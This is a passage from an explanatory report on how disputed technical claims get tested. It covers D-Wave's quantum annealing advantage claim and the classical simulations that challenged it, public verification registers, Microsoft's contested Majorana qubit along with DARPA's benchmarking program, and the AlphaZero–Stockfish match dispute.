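| Longest run | 40 nanoseconds | 20 nanoseconds; 40 for simplified bicliques (Sels) |

The number of qubits simulated can mislead on its own. At 900 qubits, Tindall and colleagues had no correct answer to compare with, so they relied on internal signs of error, which stopped growing at around 100 qubits. Mauron and Carleo, at EPFL, also inferred their error at 128 qubits. On systems of up to 50 qubits, they found that the true error rose in a straight line with an internal measure, and they extended that line to estimate the larger system's error. King and colleagues objected that a curve would have fitted just as well.

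### Which objections hold up?

D-Wave set its demanding standard in advance, in the 2024 preprint: a rival must match the annealer on every model with a known answer and reproduce the scaling up to the largest sizes. King and colleagues also point out that they never claimed two-dimensional lattices were beyond classical computers. This is fair, but D-Wave had used the two-dimensional lattice to rule out alternatives to its chain method. Flatiron's success there undermines the reason for using that method to estimate how much classical computing everything else would require.

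One of D-Wave's objections repeats the mistake of the original estimate. Flatiron's program took 15.5 seconds of processor time per pair of qubits on a 50-qubit lattice. D-Wave's largest diamond lattice has about 4.3 billion sets of four qubits, and the experiment averaged over 300 random problems:

$$4.3 \times 10^9 \times 15.5 \text{ s} \times 300 \approx 2 \times 10^{13} \text{ s} \approx 630{,}000 \text{ years}$$

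King and colleagues estimate that calculating the four-way correlations one at a time would take hundreds of thousands of processor-years, but they concede that sampling might be faster.

The objection about couplings is better supported. Nocera, Raymond and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor*, ran Flatiron's method on cubic and diamond lattices and found that its errors grew sharply with longer runs and with couplings of −1 or 1. In the worst cases, the loop corrections made the results less accurate. Flatiron had predicted that its error on cubic lattices would shrink once they grew past 54 qubits, because the shortest loops would disappear. At 128 qubits the chain method could no longer supply a correct answer, so Nocera and colleagues used the annealer as the reference. If the two machines' errors are independent, their squares add, and the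 classical error is

$$\epsilon_{\text{classical}} \approx \sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{difference}}^2 - \epsilon_{\text{annealer}}^2}$$

For example, if the two sets of results differ by 10% and the annealer's own error is 6%, the classical error is 8%. The predicted improvement did not appear; the error kept rising for couplings of −1 or 1 and was flat for the easier couplings in the longer runs. This test assumes that the annealer does not get less accurate as systems grow, which D-Wave had confirmed on square lattices of up to 90 qubits. The assumption is reasonable, but someone who doubts the annealer has little reason to accept it. The results at 54 qubits show the same weakness without relying on this assumption.

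D-Wave's strongest remaining case was the biclique, which has far too many loops for Flatiron's corrections. In *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses* (June 2026), Dries Sels, a co-author of the Flatiron paper, tried a much cruder method. Sels replaced each qubit with a classical arrow, gave the arrows random starting directions that imitate quantum uncertainty, rotated them according to the fields around them, and averaged over many trials. On small bicliques, the results had a correlation with exact calculations above 99% for short and medium runs and slightly lower for long ones, and the match improved with size. The method gave a growth exponent of 5.96, close to the theoretical value of 6, and needs very little computing. But Sels left out D-Wave's pairing of qubits, and checked a measure of overall order in each glass instead of the correlation between every two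 qubits.

*Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, 2026) comes closest to a common verdict. Roeland Wiersema, who co-wrote D-Wave's original paper and now works at Flatiron, used a refined version of the EPFL approach to simulate all four lattices at 7 and 20 nanoseconds. The errors were similar to the annealer's, although larger cubic lattices gave trouble. The simulations took hundreds of hours on graphics processors, compared with seconds on the annealer. The computation in their most demanding step grows as the sixth power of the number of qubits, so doubling the qubits multiplies it by 64. Mauron and Carleo had projected growth with only the third power, and estimated that D-Wave's largest diamond lattice would take a few hours on Frontier. Wiersema considers the computation needed for the largest and hardest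 cases still prohibitive.

D-Wave is therefore right that nobody in this exchange has matched the whole experiment. None of these simulations covers large cubic lattices, or three-dimensional lattices with couplings of −1 or 1 at the annealer's accuracy. The annealer is also much faster than Wiersema's program. But Flatiron is right that a million years is no longer a sensible estimate for the diamond lattices it simulated, at least for someone who wants only the pair correlations.

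### A public register

The Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website launched in November 2025, is meant to make such exchanges faster and more orderly. Research groups use it to post quantum and classical results for the same problems. IBM co-founded it with other organizations, and IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker* reports 30 submissions in the first few months, from contributors including Flatiron, Caltech and Los Alamos National Laboratory. A listed result is a candidate for quantum advantage, which others can still challenge.

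One of the register's three categories is for estimates of a physical quantity. Entries there give the circuit, method, result, running time and hardware. According to the Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers*, an entry also needs a mathematically provable range for the true value. In May 2026 all 14 entries had "N/A" in place of that range.

The omission matters because the answers disagree. The entries estimate a number that describes how a small disturbance spreads through a quantum system:

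| Circuit | IBM's quantum processors | Random sampling on an Apple M1 Max | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 qubits, 648 gates | 0.824 | 0.808 | 0.820 to 0.822 |
| 49 qubits, 1,296 gates | 0.649 to 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.882 to 0.943 |
| 70 qubits, 1,872 gates | 0.673 | 0.614 | 0.874 to 0.952 |

The three approaches nearly agree on the smallest circuit, but on the other two, belief propagation gives very different results from the rest. The Apple computer finished those two circuits in less than half the time the quantum processors took, so if its answers are right, there is no quantum speed advantage. Without error ranges, these figures do not show whether the Apple computer or the quantum processors were more accurate.

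### Peaked circuits

A problem with a checkable answer avoids this difficulty. Unlike Google's random circuits, a peaked circuit produces one particular string much more often than any other. Whoever builds the circuit knows the string in advance and can immediately check any answer a rival submits.

BlueQubit, a quantum software startup, built such circuits and ran them on a 56-qubit machine made by Quantinuum. To make a circuit, BlueQubit trained a short sequence of gates to produce the chosen string, then hid the structure with a disguised reshuffling of the qubits. In October 2025 it reported that the quantum machine had found the string in about two hours, while its best classical method would need an estimated 3.2 million years. *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* (2025) compared the circuits to RSA encryption, which people trust largely because attacks on it have failed,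 and did not claim that classical simulation was impossible.

By IBM's account, one of its processors began to outperform BlueQubit's classical methods in November, on a circuit with about 4,000 two-qubit gates. Within days, IBM researchers found a classical method that was faster than both. In December, an improved version of the processor solved a 5,000-gate version of the problem in under 12 minutes, compared with an estimated time of almost four months for BlueQubit's classical methods. By February 2026, new classical methods were solving BlueQubit's problems in times ranging from a few seconds to an hour.

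One of the attacks, *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits* (2026), exploits the fact that the second half of each circuit is roughly a mirror image of the first. Its program cancels gates in one half against their partners in the other. Where the hidden reshuffling gets in the way, the program swaps qubits back whenever this makes the tensor network smaller. It solved the largest circuit in about an hour on one graphics processor, half the time the quantum machine took. The original estimate of the classical running time was too high by a factor of nearly 30 billion.

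The circuit needed some hidden structure to have a known answer, and the attackers exploited that structure. Still, this dispute took four months, while D-Wave's was unresolved after eighteen. Both sides agreed on a single test, finding the string, so BlueQubit could not reply that its rivals had found the wrong kind of answer. D-Wave's experiment had dozens of parts, and the two sides never agreed on how many a classical rival had to match.

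### Results with built-in checks

In July 2026 IBM and its partners announced three more demonstrations of quantum advantage, each with a way to check the quantum result when no classical answer is available (IBM, *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*).

The first, by IBM and the University of Chicago, returns to random circuit sampling. The researchers started with a circuit made only of Clifford gates, which classical computers can simulate efficiently. They used extra qubits to detect errors and discarded the runs in which they found any. This cut the effective error per gate about tenfold in a computation with 70 error-checked qubits. They then added T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, but left the error checks unchanged. They derived a minimum fidelity for the hard computation from the easy circuit's performance and the errors detected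 in the hard one. This is a real improvement over Google's experiment, which had to infer fidelity from simplified circuits.

The second experiment, by the company Qedma with the Japanese research institute RIKEN and BlueQubit, followed the magnetization of up to 74 qubits under repeated pulses. It found lasting oscillations that did not appear in the results of two classical methods run on one of the world's largest supercomputers. The evidence for the oscillations is that two ways of correcting for noise gave the same answer, and that a partial repeat on a Quantinuum machine gave consistent results.

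The third, by the Finnish company Algorithmiq, used 56 qubits to estimate the same kind of quantity as in the register entries above. Methods from at least three classical groups gave results that differed from one another and from the quantum result. Algorithmiq applied one noise correction to what were effectively five quantum computers with different noise, and got consistent answers. It also showed how to calculate proper error ranges when an accurate model of the machine's noise exists.

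Agreement between machines is weaker evidence than the fidelity bound in the first experiment, because a correction method can bias every machine in the same direction. For instance, on the 49-qubit circuit with 1,296 gates, IBM's three runs differ by at most 0.013, but all are at least 0.03 above the Apple computer's result. Disagreement among classical programs also does not show that the quantum answer is right.

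None of these checks can show that a classical computer could not do the same job. The first experiment relies on assumptions about how hard the task is, similar to those behind Google's, and the other two rely on the fact that the methods tried so far have failed. By August, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* had begun to test the first experiment's assumptions.

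### Can a contestant keep the register?

IBM sells quantum computers, so it gains if the register appears to confirm their advantage, but there is some evidence of good faith so far. IBM's own researchers beat its processor with a classical method in November, and IBM publicized the result in February. Flatiron, whose researchers had challenged D-Wave, is listed as a contributor to both quantum and classical entries. Critics can also use the published circuits and running times to test a result without IBM's approval.

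The conflict of interest matters more in the decisions that come before any test, when someone has to choose the categories, decide what evidence is sufficient and enforce the rules. The rules require provable error ranges, but the register listed every entry, including IBM's, without them. The entries also specify circuits and gates, which suits IBM's and Quantinuum's machines but not D-Wave's annealer. In July, IBM announced that the three experiments "demonstrate quantum advantage" while the register still listed them as candidates.

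An open invitation also depends on someone accepting it. Explaining the choice of D-Wave's problem, Flatiron's Miles Stoudenmire told the Simons Foundation, "Why not pick this one that has a big claim attached to it?" A less famous claim may stay on the register only because no capable team has spent a month trying to beat it. It would help if each entry recorded every attempt, including the failures, along with who made it, the method and the computing time used.

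## Who decides when only the claimant has the device and the data?

Rivals could test the quantum claims of Google, D-Wave and BlueQubit on their own computers, because each claim was about a task that anyone could attempt. In February 2025 Microsoft made a claim that outsiders can't test this way. It announced Majorana 1, a chip that it said had eight topological qubits, which in theory make far fewer errors than other kinds. Critics doubted that the chip contained any working qubits, but only Microsoft has the chip, so nobody else can measure it to check.

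Two institutions have examined Microsoft's evidence. The journal *Nature* published a critic's objections together with Microsoft's reply and left readers to judge between them. DARPA, the US defense research agency, had experts study Microsoft's confidential data and admitted the company to the final stage of a testing program, but did not publish a detailed account of what the experts found.

### What a topological qubit would be

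Ordinary qubits are fragile because a small disturbance in one place can change what they store. A topological qubit would store information jointly in places that are far apart, so a disturbance in one place should do little harm.

Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft’s new topological quantum chip* (2025) describes how Microsoft lays aluminum wires 60 nanometers wide on a semiconductor and cools them until they conduct electricity without resistance. At the right magnetic field and voltages, the electrons should collectively behave as if there were a particle, called a Majorana, at each end of a wire. The two Majoranas together form one state, and whether an electron fills it determines the wire's parity, meaning whether the wire holds an even or odd number of electrons.

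Two such wires, joined in the shape of an H, make one qubit. Microsoft must show it can measure this qubit in two ways. The Z measurement reads the parity of one wire, and the X measurement probes both wires together. An ordinary switch also flips between two states, so a Z measurement alone can't show that a device is a qubit.

The main difficulty is that flaws in the material can produce ordinary electron states that look like Majoranas. Physicists call these states trivial.

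### The topological gap protocol

In 2023 Microsoft published an automated test, the topological gap protocol, that was meant to tell the two apart without human bias. The gap is a range of energies at which the wire has no electron states, and it protects the Majoranas from stray electrons. In theory, as the magnetic field rises, the gap closes and then reopens, and the Majoranas appear. The test looks for this pattern:

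1. A coarse scan over magnetic field and voltages looks for places where both ends of the wire show a peak in conductance at zero voltage, as Majoranas would produce.
2. A finer scan around each promising place, which takes about 24 hours, measures the conductance at each end and from one end to the other.
3. The program treats the wire as gapped at voltages where the end-to-end conductance stays below 5% of its maximum.
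4. A region passes if the gap closes and reopens while the peaks at both ends persist.

Microsoft estimates that fewer than 8% of passes are false. The estimate comes from simulated wires, for which it knows the right answer. If *n* simulated regions pass and all of them are truly topological, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of false passes is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

This formula reproduces the figures in Microsoft Quantum's 2025 *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* for groups without false passes. It gives 7.9% for the smallest group, in which 45 regions passed, and 1.4% for the largest, in which 269 passed.

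Microsoft Quantum states that this estimate holds only if real devices produce the same distribution of data as the simulations. Most of the dispute is about that condition. If none of the real wires is topological, every pass is a false positive, however well the test did in simulation.

### Retractions, a launch and an editors' note

Microsoft had reason to want an automated test. In 2018, researchers it funded reported in *Nature* what looked like near-conclusive evidence of Majoranas. Two physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, obtained the data and found problems, and *Nature* retracted the paper in 2021. *Microsoft's Majorana Qubit* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that, according to the retraction note, the researchers had corrected their data without mentioning it, and recalibration changed the key values by 8%. The researchers apologized for "insufficient scientific rigour".

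On the day Microsoft announced Majorana 1, it published a paper in *Nature* that claimed much less than the press release. The paper reported a Z measurement on single wires. *Nature*'s editors, who had seen the referees' reports, added a note to the published review file saying that the results were not evidence of Majoranas in the devices. The correction was clear and quick, but few readers open that file, while the press release circulated worldwide.

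Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, presented the missing X measurement at a physics conference in March 2025. The plot looked like random jitter, but Nayak said a statistical analysis revealed two states beneath the noise. That July, Microsoft reported in *Distinct Lifetimes for XX and ZZ Loop Measurements* (2025) that the Z state lasted 12.4 milliseconds on average, but the X state lasted only 14.5 microseconds. Microsoft estimated that its X readout was wrong 16% of the time.

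On June 2, 2026, Microsoft announced Majorana 2, which uses lead instead of aluminum. Howlett (2026), in *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip*, reports that the company now puts the lifetime at 20 seconds to a minute and aims for a practical quantum computer by 2029. This lifetime is for parity, the Z measurement, which was already the better of the two measurements. Ivezic points out that the new paper again lacks the measurement that would demonstrate a qubit. A qubit is useful only while both kinds of information survive, so the 20-second figure is little evidence of how long a computation could run.

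### Legg's comment and Microsoft's reply

Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, had criticized the gap protocol since February 2025. On June 24, 2026, *Nature* published his peer-reviewed comment, *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*, with Microsoft's reply. The comment concerns the transport data, the conductance measurements that the protocol uses. Microsoft had used the protocol to choose where to measure parity.

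| Legg's objection | Microsoft's answer |
|---|---|
| **Data range.** In device A2, the protocol found the same region gapped at one voltage setting for the wire's ends and gapless at another. The paper showed only the gapped result. | The protocol is probabilistic. Microsoft chose thresholds that keep false passes rare and accepts that the test will miss some good regions. |
| **Coding errors.** One error distorted the gap calculation. Another part of the code displayed only the largest passing region. Correcting both reveals passing regions where Microsoft never measured parity. | The first was a minor bug. The correction changes the gap by less than 5 microelectronvolts at over 96% of points and adds one region in device B. The region used for the parity measurement still passes. |
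| **Missing transport data.** The paper left out the raw conductance measurements, which seem to show many low-energy states and no clear gap. | A single state can produce a broad signal when the junctions at the wire's ends are fairly open. Finding the gap requires quantitative analysis, not visual inspection. |
| **Quantum dots.** Lopsided and negative conductance suggest that electrons were trapped in accidental pockets, a trivial explanation. | Quantum dots are one possible cause of these features among several. |

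Both sides agree that the first coding error happened. The program was supposed to compare conductance at each positive voltage with conductance at the matching negative voltage. It paired the readings by position in a list, but for one device the list ran from −66.18 to +63.64 microvolts, so the paired voltages did not match. Microsoft has posted corrected maps. The error does not undermine the parity data, which the program did not process.

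A journal reviewer asked Microsoft whether there were other regions "where things didn't work out". Microsoft answered that it had investigated the only region that passed within the "explored" range of voltage and magnetic field. Legg calls this inaccurate because other regions passed. Microsoft replies that those regions lay outside the range in which it had measured parity. On that reading the answer is true, but it doesn't tell the reviewer whether the effect failed to appear anywhere it should have. That remains unknown because Microsoft didn't measure parity in the other regions.

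Microsoft has a reasonable answer to the objection about data ranges. A test that often misses good regions will sometimes fail a region at one setting and pass it at another. In simulations, over 80% of the passing regions that Microsoft tracked still passed when it lowered the top of the magnetic field range from 3 tesla to 2.5. But a team that tries several settings and shows only the one that passed is more likely to report a false pass than the advertised rate suggests, so readers need to see the failures too.

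Microsoft left the transport data out of the paper and its supplement but deposited them in a public archive, where Legg found them. Legg had anticipated Microsoft's explanation for the broad signals, and noted that Microsoft had defined the protocol for nearly closed junctions, where such broadening should not occur. If the devices ran under other conditions, the 8% figure may not apply to them.

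Microsoft's main defense is that the objections to the protocol matter little, because the protocol was only a way to find good places to measure. It relies instead on the parity measurement itself, in which a radio-frequency signal jumped between two values, and the difference between them varied regularly with the magnetic flux through a loop containing the wire. Microsoft argues that this pattern would disappear in a wire without a gap. The signal also vanished when the team cut the loop, lowered the magnetic field or injected extra electrons, and it appeared again in a second device. Legg's comment does not analyze this signal, but objects that Microsoft originally used the gap to justify interpreting the signal as parity and now uses the signal to argue that there was a gap.

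Legg therefore showed that the gap protocol is weak evidence for a gap in these devices, but did not show that the signal has a trivial cause. Microsoft can reasonably ask for an alternative model that reproduces the signal. But even a convincing parity measurement would not establish whether Majoranas were responsible, as *Nature*'s editors noted in 2025.

### What the journal could and couldn't settle

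Other physicists are divided. Frolov told Scientific American, in *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up*, that the 2025 paper probably needs to be retracted. Anton Akhmerov of Delft called some of Legg's concerns "very much valid" but did not consider them fatal. Sankar Das Sarma, who helped develop the theory behind these devices, said in 2025 that the Z measurement was persuasive evidence of Majoranas but that "people of goodwill could disagree". Ivezic observes that unqualified claims of a working qubit come almost entirely from inside Microsoft.

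The exchange was also slow. *Nature* received Legg's comment on March 27, 2025, accepted it almost 13 months later and published it two months after that. Microsoft announced its next chip in the meantime. But the process did make Microsoft answer specific objections in public and concede an error that the original reviewers had missed.

More argument about the same data is unlikely to settle whether the qubit exists. New evidence could come from a group outside Microsoft building the same kind of device and repeating the measurements, or from Microsoft publishing a clear X measurement. QuTech (2026), a research institute in Delft, has reported single-shot parity measurements in a different kind of device. A standard charge sensor running at the same time barely responded, as expected if the two parity states carry almost the same charge. The result shows that academic groups can do this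 sort of experiment, but it does not replicate Microsoft's.

### DARPA's testing program

DARPA started its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in July 2024 to find out whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. It counts a machine as useful if its computational value, generally measured in dollars, exceeds its cost. DARPA divides the program into three stages:

| Stage | Length | Maximum funding | What the company does | Active companies on October 8, 2026 |
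|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | $1 million | Describes a plausible design for a useful machine | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
| B | 1 year | $15 million | Sets out a research plan, its risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| C | About 3 years | $300 million | Works with a government team that tests whether the machine could be built and run as designed | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

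The companies joined at different times, so the table does not rank them. Google, for example, entered Stage A only in September 2025. Microsoft and PsiQuantum came through an earlier pilot program, whose final phase has the same technical goals as Stage C. The other four Stage C companies joined them in October 2026.

The testers are US quantum experts who use federal and state facilities. Joe Altepeter, the program's first manager, promised to "do whatever we can to show that these companies' plans won't work", according to *DARPA backs multiple quantum paths in benchmarking initiative*. In Stage C, the testers examine components, subsystems and algorithms while the company continues its own work. IonQ's agreement runs through 2029. *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the testers will compare several generations of IonQ's machines with the company's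 road map.

A company can complete even Stage C without building a useful quantum computer. According to DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2024), the stage ends when DARPA and the company agree that the main risks are low enough to finalize the design and start manufacturing.

Unlike a journal, the program gives its testers access to proprietary data and prototypes, and the company does not pay them. But the government is not entirely disinterested. *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026) includes a conditional loan commitment of $150 million to PsiQuantum, so the department that tests PsiQuantum's machine may also lend the company money.

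### What a place in Stage C shows

Asked about Legg's comment, Nayak told Scientific American that DARPA had moved Microsoft into the final phase after independently evaluating its public and proprietary results "with a team of highly qualified experts". Ivezic says there were more than 50 evaluators. Their evaluation is real evidence because they saw results that Legg could not, and they could have turned Microsoft away if the private data had been hopeless.

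But Microsoft has only been admitted to Stage C, the hardest part of the test, and has not yet passed it. Micah Stoutimore, who now runs the program, described Stage C as the point where "we begin moving from plans to proof" (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). DARPA had already admitted Microsoft by April 2025, when it announced the first Stage A companies. That was a year before *Nature* accepted Legg's comment, so the decision can't be a response to the published criticism, although the testers may have considered it since.

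DARPA was also answering another question, whether Microsoft's plan was credible enough to justify expensive testing. A sensible agency might test a long shot if success would be valuable enough. How much DARPA's decision should reassure an outsider depends on how often it would admit a company whose physics doesn't work. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 20% chance that Microsoft's devices contain Majoranas, and that DARPA would admit a company with sound physics 80% of the time. If DARPA would also admit 40% of companies with unsound physics, the physicist should raise the estimate to 33%. If it would admit only 8% of them, the estimate should rise to 71%. DARPA has published no figures that would help to choose between these cases.

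Nor does DARPA's optimism about the field say much about Microsoft. The agency considers it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, partly because different technologies face different obstacles. If each of the 15 active companies had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$$

DARPA could therefore be right about the field even if every individual company, including Microsoft, will probably fail.

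### Private access and public reasons

DARPA's rules make its findings hard for outsiders to use. Testers may never disclose a company's proprietary information without permission from both the company and DARPA, so the people who know the weaknesses can't discuss them freely. Companies can generally release their own data and announce their selection as they like, so the public hears about selections from companies with something to sell. IBM said that entering Stage C "validates the strength" of its approach, and IonQ called it a significant vote of confidence.

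Rejections are even harder to interpret. DARPA named 16 companies for Stage A in April 2025, and 11 of them were in Stage B that November. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) does not explain why the other five were missing, and says more teams might follow. DARPA also removes companies from its list while they wait for their next contract, so a company's absence does not show that it failed.

Secrecy does less harm inside the US government. DARPA shares its results with other agencies, and an official deciding whether to fund or buy a machine can ask the testers what they measured. Physicists, investors and most foreign governments can't, so they have to trust DARPA's judgment without knowing exactly what it evaluated. Confidential audits of AI developers create the same problem for anyone who sees only the auditor's conclusion.

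Legg's work shows the value of letting outsiders check the reasoning behind a claim. Legg, a physicist, used an archived dataset and Microsoft's published code to find an error that the company had missed. DARPA's experts may have found the same error, or worse ones, but the public would not know.

DARPA could release more without giving away trade secrets. It could list which claims the team tested, which it accepted without testing, and which it did not consider. For Microsoft, it could state whether the team had seen a reliable X measurement, on how many devices, and whether it had reached any view on Majoranas. The rules allow this if both sides agree, so Microsoft could ask DARPA to publish those findings instead of citing its own place in the program.

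## How do makers of game-playing programs settle whose is stronger?

Two chess programs can play each other and anyone can replay the moves, whereas outsiders cannot measure Microsoft's chip. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, announced that its self-taught program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, a champion chess program, by 28 wins to none with 72 draws. The argument was about the match conditions rather than the results, and evidence from people outside DeepMind took about 18 months to arrive.

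### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The formula also works backwards, turning a match score *s* into a rating gap. AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100, so

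$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s} = 400 \log_{10}\frac{0.64}{0.36} \approx 100$$

If the two programs had been equally strong under those conditions, AlphaZero would have had about one chance in 270 million of winning all 28 decisive games, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

The formula ignores how a player reached the score, so a match with 64 wins and 36 losses would give the same 100 points. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and they depend on who is in the pool. *TCEC15* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2019) describes a tournament whose organizers fixed one program, Gull, at 3300 points. Gull then did badly, which raised the rating of every other program in its division, including the one that finished last.

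### Objections to the 2017 match

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described the match conditions in a few lines. Chess programmers found many faults in those conditions, and some estimated each fault's effect in Elo points.

The complaint about memory concerned the hash table, where a chess program stores positions it has already examined to avoid examining them again. Stockfish's parallel threads also share their findings through this table. Stockfish was searching 70 million positions a second, or 4.2 billion a minute, with one gigabyte to store them. In a forum thread titled *Alpha Zero*, Mark Watkins, posting as BB+, thought 64 gigabytes would have added 30 to 45 points. H.G. Muller, another programmer, replied that the table needed only about one and a half more doublings at 5 to 8 points each,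 or roughly 10 points in total. Mark Lefler, a developer of the rival program Komodo, guessed 50.

The time control was also unusual, giving each program exactly one minute per move. In Doggers, *AlphaZero Chess*, Stockfish co-author Tord Romstad explained that the developers had put a lot of effort into making Stockfish recognize critical moments and spend extra time on them, which a fixed minute prevents. He thought the loss of strength was significant but gave no figure. DeepMind also ran Stockfish with 64 threads, far more than its developers had properly tested.

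Stockfish 8 was a year old, and Lefler estimated that a current version would have been 40 points stronger. Muller thought the choice was reasonable because Stockfish 8 was the latest official release and had won the main computer championship in 2016.

Stockfish also had no opening book, a stored library of good first moves that programs normally use in tournaments. A forum user quoted in *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019) later found that a program similar to AlphaZero did at least 50 points worse when Stockfish had a book, though only in fast games. AlphaZero had no book either, and Muller thought it would also have benefited from one.

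The largest guess was about hardware. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, chips that Google designs for neural networks. Watkins estimated that they gave it at least 100 times Stockfish's computing power, which might be worth 200 points or more. Muller answered that the chips were different rather than more powerful, since Stockfish would be hopelessly slow on a TPU. Watkins agreed that it was probably best to compare power consumption, and guessed that the two machines used about the same amount. But Google's chips did far more work per watt. Romstad said the match compared two very different things.

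Lefler's estimates of 40 points for the old version and 50 for the memory would together nearly erase AlphaZero's lead, and Watkins's estimate of 200 would reverse it. These were guesses by experienced people, and the effects may overlap, so adding them up could count some of the same effect twice. Anyone with a large enough computer could have measured the effects of memory, version and clock by having Stockfish play itself. Muller and Lefler both called for a test of the memory.

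### A thousand games

DeepMind published a rerun in *Science* a year later. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, gives the conditions, and the Chessprogramming wiki gives the memory figure.

| | 2017 match | 2018 main match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
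| Stockfish version | 8 | 8 |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Stockfish's threads | 64 | 44, each with its own core |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Opening book | None | None |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 ordinary cores |

AlphaZero scored 155 + 839/2 = 574.5 points out of 1,000, so its lead was

$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{0.5745}{0.4255} \approx 52$$

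ChessBase, a chess news site, reported a lead of 104 points for the rerun, twice what the published results imply. It also gave Stockfish's memory in 2017 as 32 megabytes, but it was one gigabyte according to the original paper.

AlphaZero's lead roughly halved in the rerun, a drop too large to be luck. If the games are treated as independent, the 95% range for the lead is about 68 to 134 Elo points in the first match and 44 to 60 in the second. The critics were therefore probably right that the first match overstated AlphaZero's lead. But they can't determine from the rerun which objection mattered most, because DeepMind changed the memory, threads and clock together and also retrained AlphaZero. Better conditions also produce more draws, which shrink any Elo gap. As Romstad had predicted, draws rose, from 72% of games to 84%.

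The main match still used Stockfish 8 without an opening book, so DeepMind ran extra matches. AlphaZero beat a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. It also won matches that started from common human openings and from those used in the 2016 computer chess championship. These results largely answered the objections about memory, clock, threads, openings and the age of Stockfish 8. DeepMind had not tested Stockfish 10, which came out just before the paper.

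The hardware objection was harder to answer. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) states that each program ran on the hardware it was designed for, and that one of the TPUs was roughly as fast as a graphics card anyone could buy. AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. According to *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018), Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time. So AlphaZero could lose a tenfold hardware advantage and still win, but not the hundredfold advantage that Watkins suspected. Stockfish would probably have won if both programs had run on its processors, where Muller expected AlphaZero to be orders of magnitude slower. Which program is stronger therefore depends on whether both must use the same hardware, which the rules of chess do not specify.

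DeepMind had also run both sides again in the rerun, a weakness that more games could not fix. In *Alphazero news* (2018), another forum thread, the programmer Daniel Shawul asked for AlphaZero's code and trained networks, and warned that many people would not be satisfied with in-house testing. DeepMind's Matthew Lai replied that the program was closely tied to Google's systems, so releasing it would take a lot of work for little scientific value. DeepMind had instead published detailed pseudo-code so that others could rebuild the program. DeepMind released 210 of the chess games, but none from the match against the opening book.

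### Leela Chess Zero and a neutral tournament

Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero by using its method to make an open-source program called Leela Chess Zero. According to the chess website Lichess, the main difference is that Leela plays in public tournaments and anyone can download it.

Leela's most important test was the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a tournament whose organizers choose the computers, time limits and openings. In the 2019 season that Haworth and Hernandez describe, conventional programs ran on a 44-core server and neural-network programs on a machine with two graphics cards. The finalists' hardware therefore still differed, but neither had chosen it. They played 100 games from 50 openings, each playing White once in every opening.

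Stockfish narrowly beat Leela in the final that ended in February 2019, with 10 wins to 9 and 81 draws. Leela won the next final that spring, by 53½ to 46½. Haworth and Hernandez put Leela's lead at about 27 Elo points, and the Elo formula gives 24. Leela won nine of the 50 pairs of games, Stockfish won three, and the other 38 were level. Leela's winning margin was about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for ruling out luck, so the match was weak evidence that Leela was the stronger program. But together the two finals made it very hard to believe that AlphaZero had succeeded mainly because Stockfish was handicapped, since Leela used the same method and had now matched a properly configured Stockfish.

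This replicated DeepMind's method but not its match. AlphaZero never played in TCEC, so the only evidence for its 52-point lead is still DeepMind's own report. By 2019 few people had reason to care about the exact figure. Stockfish's developers then borrowed from their rivals, adding a small neural network in time for the nineteenth season, in 2020, according to *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20*.

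Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the later results. Stockfish has won every season since the eighteenth. In September 2025 it beat Leela by 57½ to 42½, almost exactly the margin by which AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish in 2018. In April 2026 it beat a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 to 41. Unlike a single match, a standing tournament can correct itself, because every title has a date and the loser can return in a few months with a better program.

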